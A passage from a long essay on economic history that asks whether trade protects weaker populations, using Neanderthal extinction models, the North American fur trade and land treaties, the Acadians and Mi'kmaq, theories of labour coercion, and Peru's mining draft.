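|---|---|---|
| Modern humans without trade | 4.5 | 67% |
| Neanderthals without trade | 5.25 | 57% |
| Modern humans with trade | 6 | 50% |

If nobody trades, the Neanderthal population keeps growing until 57% of the game is left. Modern humans then get about 2.6 units each, too little to replace themselves, and die out. If modern humans trade, they reduce the game to 50%, and the Neanderthals get about 2.6 units each and die out instead. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. When two populations depend on the same limited resource, the one that can live on the scarcest supply eliminates the other, even if neither attacks. The shared game has the same effect here as scarce land in Barnett's formula for wages.

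The model described in *economist human evolution* (2005), a blog post that quotes The Economist, started with two populations of equal ability. The best hunters specialised in hunting and the bad ones made other goods. The model then showed that modern humans could win even if they were individually weaker. Depending on the numbers chosen, the Neanderthals took between 2,500 and 30,000 years to disappear. The true figure falls in that range, but almost any figure would, so the match isn't evidence for the theory. Even so, Eric Beinhocker's popular economics book *The Origin of Wealth*, quoted in Salon's *The paleoeconomic case for free trade* (2006), states outright that trade gave modern humans "the critical advantage".

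The result depends heavily on the assumption that Neanderthals did not specialise at all. Shogren defended it on the grounds that their technology hardly changed for many thousands of years, but slow invention doesn't show that everybody in a camp did the same jobs. In *An individual-based comparative advantage model*, Smith used archaeological data on group sizes, tasks and skills to estimate how much each population could gain by giving every task to the member best at it. Modern humans gained 17–19% and Neanderthals 11–13%. By those figures, specialisation gave modern humans an edge of only about 4–7%, so the Neanderthals would have won in the example above, where they are a sixth better at hunting. Trade also takes time and effort. If this reduced the modern humans' meat supply by more than an eighth, the Neanderthals would win without specialising at all.

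In *Coevolution of human speech and trade*, Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2008) explain how trade could take hold in one population but not in another that began much like it. Specialising is risky unless other people will trade. Suppose a self-sufficient person gets 10 units of food. Someone who specialises and finds a partner gains 4 but loses 1 to searching and bargaining, and ends up with 13, while someone who specialises and finds no partner ends up with 6. Specialising is then the better choice on average only if more than four in seven potential partners are willing to trade. Below that share, nobody has a reason to start, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

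Finding a trading partner and bargaining are harder when people are scattered or can't speak well. Neanderthals lived at low densities, which could have kept them from trading however clever they were. Two populations might fail to trade with each other for the same reasons. If strangers without a common language have to spend 3 units on finding and understanding a partner, specialising is worthwhile only if more than six in seven will trade. Like Grace's ants, they could have something to offer but no easy way to arrange a deal.

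In the 2005 model, modern humans trade only with each other, which helps them and harms the Neanderthals. The model therefore doesn't test whether trade between a stronger and a weaker party protects the weaker one. An optimist could even take some encouragement from the example, because the Neanderthals are ruined by being shut out of the market. Even as they are dying out, one of their better hunters, working full time, could bring in 7 units and, if allowed to trade, pay modern humans at most 3 for clothes and live comfortably on the other 4.

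### When the weaker party is in the market

*On market forces and human evolution* (Saint-Paul, 2006) models what happens when strong and weak people belong to the same market. Everyone needs two goods to survive, called fight and defence, and inherits a strong or weak ability to produce each. In the simplest case, survival depends on whichever good a person has less of.

The abilities in the next table are invented. Working full time, a person who is strong at both fight and defence can produce 10 units of either. Someone with the weak gene can produce 5 units of fight or 8 of defence. In the long run, the strong people set the price, and because they produce both equally well, one unit of fight trades for one unit of defence.

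| Type of person | Amount of each good if self-sufficient | Amount of each good with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at both | 5 | 5 |
| Weak at defence only | 4.4 | 5 |
| Weak at fight only | 3.3 | 5 |
| Weak at both | 3.1 | 4 |

Without trade, natural selection eventually eliminates everyone who isn't strong at both activities. With trade, people who are weak at only one can also survive, because they can specialise in what they do well and buy the rest. This protection supports part of what optimists say about comparative advantage.

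But trade doesn't save those who are weak at both tasks. They specialise in defence, where they have a comparative advantage, and end up with 30% more than they could make alone. They still have a fifth less than everybody else, so fewer of them live to have children, and their type disappears even though nobody robs them or refuses to trade with them. Under Ricardo's theorem, trade gives people more than they could produce alone, but natural selection favours those who have more than their neighbours.

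Trade can even speed up the spread of strong people's genes at first, because strong people gain so much from trade while they are scarce. As they multiply, the price of what they sell falls, and people with only one weakness catch up.

The result applies only where income determines who lives to have children. That was probably the case for Ice Age hunters, but it isn't in a rich country where poor people raise as many children as rich ones. Saint-Paul's model also concerns inherited types within one interbreeding population, so it applies to Neanderthals only by analogy. Still, it comes closer than the 2005 model to the claim that comparative advantage protects people who are worse at everything.

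### Competition without trade

In Chu's own model, competition over land can eliminate a population even when there is no trade. Two populations live by hunting and gathering on a fixed amount of land, and the larger one occupies more of it. People divide their food between themselves and their children. A population grows faster if its members hunt better, work more, want more children or need less food to raise each child.

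Whether the slower-growing population survives depends on how strongly population size affects the division of land. Chu divides the land using Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula for contests over output, with numbers of people in place of weapons and φ in place of *m*, the measure of how decisive an advantage is. The two populations split the land equally if φ is 0, whatever their sizes, and in proportion to their sizes if φ is 1. Chu proves that both populations survive if φ is below 1, and that one of them dies out if φ equals 1.

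Coexistence may not mean much when φ is close to 1. Suppose that modern humans have a 10% advantage in the combination of traits that drives growth, and that output rises with the square root of labour.

| φ | Modern humans for each Neanderthal in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 45 |
| 1 | No Neanderthals left |

The more productive population can be the one that dies out. Suppose φ is 1, a modern human gets 10 units of food and a Neanderthal 12, and both use 40% of it to raise children. If a modern human child takes 4 units to raise, each adult raises one and the population holds steady. If a Neanderthal child takes 6, each adult raises only 0.8. The Neanderthals then eat better than the modern humans but lose a fifth of their number every generation. Chu infers that Neanderthals probably did eat better until they died out. But the evidence that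 their children took more food to raise is weak. It includes an old argument, based on pelvis size, that Neanderthal pregnancies lasted at least 11 months, which few anthropologists now accept.

William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki attribute modern humans' advantage to culture, meaning the tools and knowledge that a population shares. In their 2016 model, culture raises the number of people that the land can support, and the two populations compete for some of the same resources. Suppose the land can support 1,000 Neanderthals, and each modern human uses up half as much of what Neanderthals need as another Neanderthal would. Modern humans then eliminate the Neanderthals only if their culture lets the land support at least 2,000 modern humans. If the two populations need exactly the same resources, any cultural advantage is enough.

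A small band of newcomers can therefore displace a larger resident population. The advantage can also grow over time, since a larger population may invent more and retain more skills, while a shrinking one loses them. In the model, displacement can occur even if both populations learn equally well and one starts with a higher level of culture. The model's weakness is that archaeologists can't measure a "level of culture" independently of the success it is supposed to explain.

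### Chance, dilution and climate

Modern humans may not have needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman modelled Europe as a fixed number of places for bands. Bands died out at random, and neighbouring bands of either kind could take their places. The two kinds were equally good at everything, but modern human bands kept arriving from outside. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) reports that the 2017 simulations used bands of 50 to 1,000 people and a total population of 5,000 to 70,000.

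If there are 100 places and Neanderthals fill all but one, the newcomers' descendants have a one in 100 chance of eventually filling them all. After 300 such arrivals, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 95%, and Neanderthals have no population elsewhere that could return. The model doesn't explain why modern humans had such a population, but it shows that the replacement alone doesn't prove that they were more capable.

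In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of between 50 and 5,000 people over 10,000 years, with no modern humans in the model. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations. If people also had trouble finding mates, so that no more than a quarter of women gave birth in a year, populations of up to 1,000 could die out. When random variation in births and deaths was added, populations of every size they tried could die out. The Goyet genome weakens the inbreeding part of this explanation, at least for western Europe before the final collapse. Chance variation in a small population remains a plausible cause, but Neanderthals had been few for a very long time, and it would be quite a coincidence if chance wiped them out just as modern humans arrived.

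Amadei and colleagues propose that the Neanderthals mixed with the newcomers until little of their own DNA remained. Modern humans join Neanderthal tribes at intervals, replacing a fraction *x* of the breeding adults each time, and nobody's genes give them an advantage. After *j* rounds, the Neanderthal share of the tribe's DNA is

(1 − *x*)^*j*

If *x* is one in 15, it takes about 77 rounds for 99% of people to have only the modern human version of a typical gene. With 150 years between rounds, that comes to about 11,500 years. For the process to take 10,000 to 30,000 years, *x* has to be between roughly 0.8% and 8%.

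This is hard to reconcile with the DNA of the last Neanderthals. If 2% of a tribe's adults were newcomers every 100 years, a third of its DNA would be modern human after 2,000 years. None of the 16 late Neanderthals shows anything close to that. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge such conflicting data and suggest that mixing was uneven, so that anyone we can still recognise as a late Neanderthal came from an isolated group. That could explain one or two unmixed individuals, but it becomes less convincing as more are found. The model also needs more time than the roughly 7,000 years of overlap in Europe, so it includes earlier contacts in the Middle East.

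Climate may have weakened the Neanderthals before modern humans arrived. Shao and colleagues simulated the Iberian Peninsula and found that Neanderthals there lived mainly in coastal refuges and were already declining by then, probably because of a severe cold spell nearly 50,000 years ago. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, across the continent, the most suitable land made up 2.2% of the study area at the start of the period and 3.5% between 64,000 and 51,000 years ago, so Neanderthals weren't running out of habitat. The study stops before their final decline, so it can't rule out that later cold spells contributed. Neanderthals had already survived several ice ages, so an explanation based on climate alone would also need to account for why this one was different.

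Several of these causes could have acted together. A cold spell could have split the Neanderthals into small groups, some of which died out by chance while modern humans took over the best hunting grounds. Competition fits the timing better than any other single cause, but the archaeological record doesn't show whether modern humans won because of trade, culture, larger numbers or children who took fewer resources to raise.

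### Less capable, or only fewer?

Neanderthals are a useful comparison for a weaker party only if they were less capable, which is far from certain. Their brains were at least as large as ours, they were stronger, and they had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years. In the models of Chu and of Horan and his colleagues, Neanderthals can lose despite being better hunters. If modern humans won because they cooperated in larger groups, the difference in capability was between societies rather than individuals. That would be unlike Ricardo's example, where the Portuguese are faster at making both goods.

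There is no good evidence that modern humans exterminated the Neanderthals. At Goyet, in Belgium, somebody butchered and ate at least four Neanderthal women or adolescent girls and two boys, and chemical traces in the bones suggest that the victims came from elsewhere. Modern humans had probably not reached Belgium yet, so the killers may well have been other Neanderthals.

The amount of DNA Neanderthals left doesn't rule out absorption, in which they joined modern human groups and had descendants there. If every Neanderthal had merged into a modern human population ten times as large, the mixed population would have had about 9% Neanderthal ancestry at first. Tsoupas and colleagues report that the initial share may have been 6–10%, before natural selection removed the more harmful variants. But the Neanderthal DNA in people alive today is slightly closer to that of a Neanderthal from Croatia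 than to the Goyet genome, which suggests that most of the interbreeding happened outside northwestern Europe. The Neanderthals of Belgium and northern France therefore probably have few or no living descendants, although some other Neanderthals have billions.

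## Trade, treaties and war in North America

Writers on AI disagree about how much Europeans in North America traded with Native Americans, even though merchants kept accounts of what they bought from them. Some say that Europeans hardly traded and instead took what they wanted, as one would expect of a much stronger party. Others say this is plainly wrong, and point to the fur and deerskin trades, the large areas of land that colonists bought, and the years when Massachusetts accepted wampum, a Native shell bead, as legal money.

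The accounts support the claim that trade was extensive. It lasted more than two centuries, and for a long time Europeans around Hudson Bay had almost no other dealings with the people who lived there. But Native Americans lost most of their land, often to governments whose merchants were still buying from them.

### Furs and deerskins

European merchants began dealing regularly in North American furs in the late sixteenth century. They wanted beaver above all, because hatters could press its soft underfur into felt. The best records come from the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm chartered in 1670 that traded from posts on the coast of what is now northern Canada. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis have used these records to work out what the company bought and what it gave in return. In the 1720s its largest post, York Factory, took in about 35,000 beaver skins a year.

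The company kept its books in "made beaver", the value of one prime beaver skin. On the official list a gallon of brandy cost 4 made beaver and a blanket cost 7, though post managers usually charged more. Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Agents of their Own Desires*, calculate that in 1730 hunters brought in furs worth 47,656 made beaver and received goods and gifts worth 33,734, or 71% of the furs' list value. This percentage shows how the terms of trade changed, but because the list was an accounting device, it doesn't show that hunters were cheated. It stayed near 70% while the company was the only buyer in the region. French traders moved inland in the 1730s, and by the early 1750s the percentage had reached 115%. Ricardo's theorem doesn't determine how the gains from trade are divided, and here a second buyer gave the sellers a much larger share.

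Native customers turned down poor-quality goods, and the London office told its managers to sell Brazilian tobacco to the company's own staff only if it was too damaged for Native buyers to accept. In 1740 hunters spent 44% of their earnings at York Factory on guns, knives and other equipment, 9% on household goods such as kettles and blankets, and 24% on tobacco and alcohol. The rest went on cloth and other luxuries. The brandy they bought came to no more than ten small drinks a year for each adult in the region.

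The southeastern deerskin trade was also large, and it did more harm. Charleston shipped about 50,000 skins a year in the early eighteenth century. Carlos and Lewis quote a 1772 protest by Choctaw leaders that rum was flooding their country "like a great Sea".

Carlos and Lewis estimate that Native families around York Factory lived about as well as poor English ones, with better food and clothing but worse housing. Binnema (2012), reviewing their book *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, finds it hard to know what to make of a comparison between such different ways of life. The evidence that hunters wanted the trade is firmer. When the Hudson's Bay Company offered more for furs, hunters trapped more and spent the extra income on luxuries.

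They could also have managed without it. Hunting, fishing and other traditional work took at least three-quarters of their labour, and in the eighteenth century they bought no food from the posts and even sold fish and fowl to the traders. Like England in Ricardo's example, they could fall back on self-sufficiency if the price was too low.

### How trappers became less necessary

York Factory, a Hudson's Bay Company post, drew its furs from nearly a million square kilometres, where perhaps 8,600 people lived. Only Native hunters trapped there, and the company's few employees had neither the skill nor the numbers to replace them. Seizing one year's furs would have ended the supply, and soldiers couldn't have followed scattered families through the forest all winter. Carlos and Lewis write that "neither side was in a position to coerce the other". War interrupted the fur supply, so the company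 even tried to keep the peace between Native groups by setting up separate posts for old enemies.

For a time, hatters needed something else that only Native people supplied. Good felt required some beaver skins that people had worn as clothing for a year or more. Wearing them rubbed off the coarse outer hairs and loosened the coating on the fine ones. Between 1713 and 1726, worn skins sold in London for an average of 6.6 shillings, against 5.5 for fresh ones. Then hatters learned to get the same effect by brushing fresh skins with mercury salts dissolved in nitric acid, although the process poisoned the hatters. From 1730, worn skins sold for less than fresh ones in almost every year. Wearing a skin no longer raised its price, though trappers could still sell fresh ones.

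Then the beaver themselves became scarce. The table uses Carlos and Lewis's figures for York Factory and London, and the last column is the product of the other two.

| Period | Beaver skins a year at York Factory | London price per skin | Value in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1720s | 35,000 | 6.8 shillings | £11,900 |
| 1740–43 | 34,300 | 7.8 shillings | £13,400 |
| 1750s | 18,000 | 12.6 shillings | £11,300 |
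| 1760s (prices to 1763) | 15,500 | 13.7 shillings | £10,600 |

The number of skins fell by more than half, but their value fell by only about a tenth, so the trade looked healthier than the beaver were. French traders took some of the missing skins. To estimate how many animals were left, Carlos and Lewis use a model in which a population of *X* beaver grows each year by

*aX* − *bX*²

A beaver population adds the most animals a year at half its maximum size, because a smaller one has fewer parents and a larger one has less food for each animal. In simulations, the stock stayed near that level until the 1730s, then fell by about half. At the lower level it adds a quarter fewer animals a year, so the decline continues unless hunters take fewer.

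Custom made it harder for hunters to conserve beaver. A family could stop outsiders from trapping on its territory for trade, but not from killing beaver for food, because anyone might need to do the same in a bad winter. A hunter who spared an animal therefore couldn't count on finding it the next year. Carlos and Lewis (1999), in *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade*, found that at Fort Churchill, which French traders didn't reach, the company kept the prices it paid for furs low even as European prices rose, and the beaver population held up. Elsewhere, competition between traders got hunters better terms but also depleted the beaver.

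Smallpox killed about 18% of the people around York Factory in 1781 and 1782, according to eCampusOntario's *Economics of Fur Trade*. In 1821 the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its main Canadian rival and again became the only buyer across most of the north. It paid in credit, which hunters could spend only at its posts. Nobody had found better trappers, but demand for felt fell as Europeans switched to cheaper silk hats. Josephy Library's *How much was a beaver pelt worth* dates this switch to between the 1820s and the 1840s.

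### Anderson and McChesney's model

Settlers, unlike fur traders, wanted the land itself. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) ask why settlers sometimes bought land and sometimes fought for it. In their model, each side estimates what it would get from a war and refuses any agreement worse than that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of land is worth 100 to a group of settlers and 60 to the tribe that lives there, and that a war would cost each side 20. If both sides expect an equal chance of winning, war is worth 30 to the settlers, so they would rather buy the land at any price below 70 than fight. War is worth 10 to the tribe, so it would rather sell at any price above 10 than fight. The table shows how the results change with the two sides' expectations and with who pays for the settlers' war.

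| Settlers' chance of winning | Who pays for the settlers' war | Most the settlers would pay | Least the tribe would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides say 50% | Settlers | 70 | 10 |
| Settlers say 95%, tribe says 50% | Settlers | 25 | 10 |
| Settlers say 95%, tribe says 50% | Taxpayers elsewhere | 5 | 10 |
| Both sides say 95% | Settlers | 25 | 0 |

No price suits both sides in the third row, so they fight. In this example, war happens only if the settlers are overconfident and someone else pays for the soldiers. If taxpayers paid but both sides expected an even fight, the settlers would still offer up to 50.

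A bargain also has to be workable. The American Conservative, summarising the argument, notes that many Plains tribes followed the bison and had less clearly defined claims to land than tribes further east. A buyer would have found it harder to tell who could sell a stretch of prairie and whether a sale would bind everyone who hunted there.

Anderson and McChesney found that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles soared while treaties stopped. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the standing army that the United States built up during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Until then, settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards, they could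 lobby Washington to send troops, and officers could win promotion by fighting.

### Was it the army?

The army is a poor place to start in explaining the change. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, another summary of the same work, describes frequent treaties and few battles only until about 1830, well before the war with Mexico. The war against the Seminoles of Florida began in 1835 and employed 41,122 men, many of them militia and volunteers, according to a count reproduced by Access Genealogy. Windisch (2018) also argues that a disastrous defeat by Native forces in the Ohio country in 1791 persuaded American politicians to accept a standing army. The army was therefore partly a result of wars with Native Americans as well as a cause of them.

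But settlers could pass on the cost of war without a standing army. History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* points out that settler paramilitaries drew federal money for raids on Native villages long before the 1840s. This weakens the claim about the army but supports the more general claim about who pays for war.

The claim that officers wanted war to advance their careers is weaker still. The American Conservative quotes General William Sherman, who wrote in 1866 that he didn't see how "we can make a decent excuse for an Indian war". But many officers blamed settlers for provoking massacres, according to the Hoover Institution, and settlements generally came before forts. According to a US Army history hosted by ibiblio, the army remained larger than before the Civil War but shrank for a decade after 1867, while the fighting continued. This suggests that war did little to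 protect the army's budget.

The treaty count stops at 1871 because Congress ended treaty-making with tribes that year, as the Minnesota Libraries Publishing Project notes. Officials kept negotiating deals with tribes after that but called them "agreements".

Disease greatly weakened Native Americans relative to settlers. According to an essay in the literary magazine VQR, epidemics killed about 85% of the Mandan people of the upper Missouri within a generation, and 70% of Native Californians died in the first decade of American rule, mostly from disease. But in Anderson and McChesney's model, a tribe that both sides know to be weak sells its land cheaply instead of fighting. Disease therefore explains low land prices better than it explains a rising number of battles.

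The growth of the settler population probably mattered more. The United States had about 4 million inhabitants in 1790, 17 million in 1840 and 50 million in 1880. More settlers made land more valuable and created more places where a quarrel could start. Railways brought settlers and then soldiers onto the Plains. According to Lumen Learning, both railways and settlements were incompatible with the long journeys that Plains peoples made to hunt and trade. Bison had fed Plains peoples for 10,000 years, according to the Montana Historical Society, and the near-destruction of the herds then left these peoples without the means to refuse a bad offer.

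Native nations had also lost the rival powers that once competed for their alliance. France gave up its mainland colonies in 1763, and Britain stopped supporting Native resistance in the United States after the War of 1812. In Canada, Britain still needed Native allies against the Americans, and fighting between settlers and Native peoples was rarer there until Canada became self-governing in 1867. Canadian settlers didn't pay for their wars either. Britain did, but the government in London also decided whether to fight, and it had reasons not to. A subsidy for war is most dangerous when the people who stand to gain land also have a large say in whether to fight.

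### Sales under threat

The early period was less voluntary than a count of treaties can suggest. In *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis at Montana State University, Wood (1992) examined the terms of treaties between the United States and Native tribes and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for land.

In the invented example, the tribe values its land at 60 and would never sell for less if it were free to refuse. In the last row, where both sides expect the tribe to lose a war, it sells for 25 at most. Both sides prefer this deal to war, so there is no battle, and the historian counts the sale as another treaty.

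Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object to a model that offers only a choice between raiding and trading. In their own model, settlers first decide how much violence to use, the Native group decides how much to resist, and the settlers then offer a price for the land, with war following if the group refuses. They find that even settlers who expect to buy use violence beforehand to pay less. Violence here includes settling in ways that drove off game and spread disease, which the legal scholar Eric Kades has described as a cheap means of getting land. In their model, outside support that makes resistance easier reduces the violence and raises the price.

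Tribes selling land also lacked the competition among buyers that had helped hunters at York Factory, who could take their furs to the French. Britain declared private purchases of Native land void unless the government approved them, and the United States kept the same rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1823. The government, which commanded the army, was therefore the only legal buyer when a tribe was under pressure to sell.

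Trade itself could put pressure on Native peoples to give up land. By 1773 the Creeks and Cherokees owed so much to deerskin merchants that they ceded more than two million acres in Georgia to clear their debts. Thomas Jefferson wrote privately in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Native people run into debt, because they would then part with land to pay it.

The Independent Institute puts total payments for Native land at about $800 million by the twentieth century. Spread over the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii, that comes to roughly 40 cents an acre. Much of this land was dry or mountainous, but from 1820 the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for what it resold. A count of treaties and battles would also include as treaties some sales that the owners hadn't agreed to. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the nation's remaining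 land in the southeast, against the wishes of its elected chief and most of its people. Soldiers removed those who stayed, and thousands died during the removal.

### The Acadians and the Mi'kmaq

French colonists called Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century without a war between them. They settled around the Bay of Fundy, in what are now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, and grew from about 500 people in 1671 to 16,000 in 1755. By 1755 the Mi'kmaq numbered perhaps 2,200 to 2,500, so the Acadians outnumbered them about seven to one. The Acadians also had plenty of guns.

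The Mi'kmaq and the Acadians could both gain from trade, but that did not guarantee peace between them. The Mi'kmaq supplied furs and game, while the Acadians supplied cloth, tools and farm produce and shipped furs to market. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, point out that the fur trades of Hudson Bay, Quebec, New York and New England were each much larger than Acadia's, yet violence broke out often in those regions. They conclude that comparative advantage was not enough to keep the peace.

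Their own explanation is that nobody else would pay for a war. Suppose that a war would cost 500 and win ten families land worth 100 in total. If the ten families have to pay for it, each gains 10 and pays 50, so they don't fight. If a thousand families across an empire share the cost, each pays 0.5. Each of the ten is then 9.5 better off, and the others lose too little to object much. In 1665 France sent 1,200 soldiers to Quebec, a colony of 3,215 people, and they fought the Mohawks at the king's expense. Acadia got almost no such help. France neglected it, and Britain, which took it over in 1713, hardly governed it.

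Decisions about war and peace also needed wide agreement. Acadian parish assemblies aimed for near-unanimity, and Mi'kmaq chiefs had to be unanimous, so a few families who wanted a neighbour's land couldn't easily commit everyone else to fighting for it.

The Acadians mostly left the wooded uplands to the Mi'kmaq and made farms out of coastal marsh. They built earth banks about five feet high, with gates that let fresh water drain and kept the sea out. Candela and Geloso see all this labor as a promise to keep the peace, since the builders would lose a great deal in a war. The Acadians also had wealth worth stealing, since Candela and Geloso estimate that their incomes in 1701 were 1.7 to 2.1 times those of colonists in Quebec.

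The marshes may explain more of the peace between the Acadians and the Mi'kmaq than Candela and Geloso allow. They gave the Acadians good farmland that the Mi'kmaq used much less than the woods, so the two had little land to fight over, whatever their political arrangements. The peace also didn't last long enough to show what would happen when the marshes were full. The Acadian population grew 4.7% a year between 1710 and 1755. At that rate it would have reached about 128,000 by 1800, and some of those people would surely have wanted the uplands.

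Outsiders broke the peace. Settlers in New England had wanted the Acadians' farms for decades, and one letter in colonial newspapers described the land as being as good "as any in the World". New England merchants had bought furs from the Acadians and sold them goods, but this trade didn't restrain the people who wanted the land. In 1755, British forces led by the governor of Massachusetts began deporting the Acadians without clear approval from London. They removed about 7,000, and another 3,500 fled. The colonists who had pressed for the expulsion left Britain to pay most of the cost.

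The land lost much of its value. The marshes flooded and the forest grew back before new settlers arrived, and the people who knew how to maintain the banks had gone. The region's economy stagnated for decades. The Mi'kmaq now faced settlers backed by a government that often ignored Mi'kmaq land claims and regulated where the Mi'kmaq could sell their goods and at what price. Settlers took village sites for shipyards, mills and farms. By the end of the century, settlers outnumbered the Mi'kmaq by more than twenty to one.

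### When land was worth more than furs

While the fur trade lasted, it brought Native hunters useful goods on terms they helped to set, and it gave the company at Hudson Bay a reason to keep them alive and at peace. But hardly any Europeans wanted to farm the land where they hunted. In the early 1740s, York Factory's beaver sold for about £13,400 a year in London, or about threepence per square kilometre of hunting ground. A buyer who paid the United States $1.25 an acre for farmland had to earn about $15 a year per square kilometre to get a 5% return, which is well over a hundred times as much, even allowing for changes in prices between the two dates. Where crops would grow, no plausible price for furs could have made trade with the hunters worth more to newcomers than the hunters' land.

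The settlers had secure property rights among themselves, but these didn't extend to their Native neighbours. Murtazashvili, in *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands*, describes how squatters in the United States occupied public land before the government had put it up for sale, and sometimes before it had reached a settlement with the tribes. The squatters were too numerous to evict, so the government eventually recognised their claims. Over the same period it forced Native nations onto reservations, and later held much of their land in trust so that they couldn't sell it. Property rules among the strong didn't protect the weak here, because denying Native nations the same rights didn't make the settlers' own property less secure.

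Farmers eventually wanted the southern part of the Hudson's Bay Company's territory too. In 1869 the company agreed to give up its claim to the whole region for £300,000 and a share of the best farmland, and Canada took over the next year. Nobody had consulted the people who had supplied the company with furs for two centuries. At treaty talks in 1874, the Saulteaux chief Pasqua pointed to a company officer and said that his people wanted the money, but they didn't get it.

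## Colonies that wanted labour and colonies that wanted land

Newcomers to the Canadian prairies wanted the land of the people living there and no longer much needed their furs. Other conquerors came mainly for workers. If being useful protects a weaker population, conquered peoples should have fared better where conquerors wanted their labour than where conquerors wanted only their land.

| Place and period | Did the newcomers want the people's labour? | Did they want the land? |
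|---|---|---|
| Southern Peru, 1573–1812 | Yes | Some did, but the state held them back |
| Southern Peru, late 19th century | Less | Yes |
| Northern Congo, 1892–1906 | Yes | Only for its wild rubber |
| Tasmania, from about 1820 | Hardly | Yes |
| Tierra del Fuego before 1880 | No | No |
| Tierra del Fuego after 1880 | Hardly | Yes |

Disease killed people in all these places, whether or not colonists wanted their labour. A fair comparison separates those deaths from deaths by violence, hunger and overwork, as far as the records allow.

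### Why scarce workers can lose their freedom

Scarce workers usually earn high wages, but their scarcity also gives employers a reason to stop them from leaving. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, drew this conclusion from the history of Russian serfdom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family farming free land grows ten sacks of grain and needs four to live. It won't work for a landowner who pays less than ten, and a landowner who pays ten has nothing left. If the government forbids the family to leave, the landowner can take up to six. Domar infers that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all coexist, although any two of them can.

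Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, Russia conquered the Volga valley, and peasants left the central estates for its better soil. Meanwhile, the state paid its soldiers in land, which was worthless to them without people to work it. The soldiers wanted the government to stop peasants from moving. The largest landowners opposed this for a time because they could outbid the soldiers for workers.

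Conversely, as a population grows and land becomes scarce, competition pushes a free worker's pay down towards the four sacks needed to keep a serf. The landowner can then live on rent from the land and has no need to own people, who become "free provided they stay poor".

Domar admitted that free land doesn't lead to bondage by itself. The northern American colonies had plenty of land but never used slaves in large numbers, and he treated the government's decision as something his model couldn't explain. The Black Death of 1348 is a harder case for him because it made English labour scarce, yet serfdom didn't return. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* gives the usual explanation, that the plague left farms vacant and so gave peasants somewhere else to go.

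Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, build a model in which both things can happen. An employer spends money on threats, which may mean guards, friendly courts or confiscating workers' papers. A worker who refuses the job gets the value of the best alternative, *u*, less the harm the employer can do, *t*. The employer pays a wage only if the work succeeds, and harder work makes success more likely. Let *e* be the chance of success and *P* what success is worth. When the employer offers the cheapest terms the worker will accept, profit comes to

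*e*(*P* − *u* + *t*) − *C* − *D*

where *C* depends on how much effort the employer wants and *D* is the cost of the threats. One more unit of threat lets the employer cut the wage by one unit, but this saves money only when a wage is due. An employer who expects success nine times in ten saves 0.9 on average, while one who expects it half the time saves 0.5. Employers who want hard work therefore threaten more. If workers have a better alternative, effort costs more to obtain, so employers settle for less of it and threaten less.

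When labour becomes scarce, *P* rises because less output reaches the market, and *u* rises because other employers want workers too. Coercion increases if *P* rises by more than *u*. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Value of success (*P*) | Worker's alternative (*u*) | *P* − *u* | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an epidemic | 20 | 8 | 12 | |
| Afterwards, if crop prices rise most | 28 | 10 | 18 | Increases |
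| Afterwards, if towns compete for workers | 23 | 16 | 7 | Decreases |

Klein and Ogilvie used this framework in *Was Domar Right?* to study 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, landlords coerced serfs more where there was more land per worker, as Domar expected, but the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Bohemia already had serfdom, so the study shows what made it harsher, not how it began.

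The model gives little reason to hope that usefulness will bring good treatment. A coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer has more to gain from threats. A market in slaves therefore harms slaves by moving them to the most productive owners. Workers are better off when they can leave, just as Ricardo's England could refuse a bad price because it could make its own wine. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do find that free labour is better suited to jobs that depend on certain skills. Coerced workers avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to their current master, so force works poorly in those jobs.

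### The draft for Potosí

Epidemics had killed many of Peru's workers before Spain began drafting men for its mines in 1573. Wages had risen, and silver output had fallen below the level that free workers had reached in the 1550s. The Crown avoided paying the higher wages by requiring more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. This draft, called the *mita*, lasted almost 240 years. It took more than 17,000 men at a time, some of whom walked 1,000 kilometres each way.

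Officials had reasons to keep the drafted population alive. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) reports that they considered the risk of destroying it, as earlier Spanish mining had done in the Caribbean. Inspectors toured the country to work out how much tribute each district could pay without starving. The mines paid conscripts far less than a subsistence wage, so their villages had to feed them, and villages could do that only if they kept their farmland. For this reason, and to keep estate owners from competing for the men, the Crown discouraged Spaniards from setting up large estates, or haciendas, in the drafted districts. In 1689 a drafted district near the boundary of the drafted area had one hacienda on average. Dell estimates that it would have had about eleven more without the draft.

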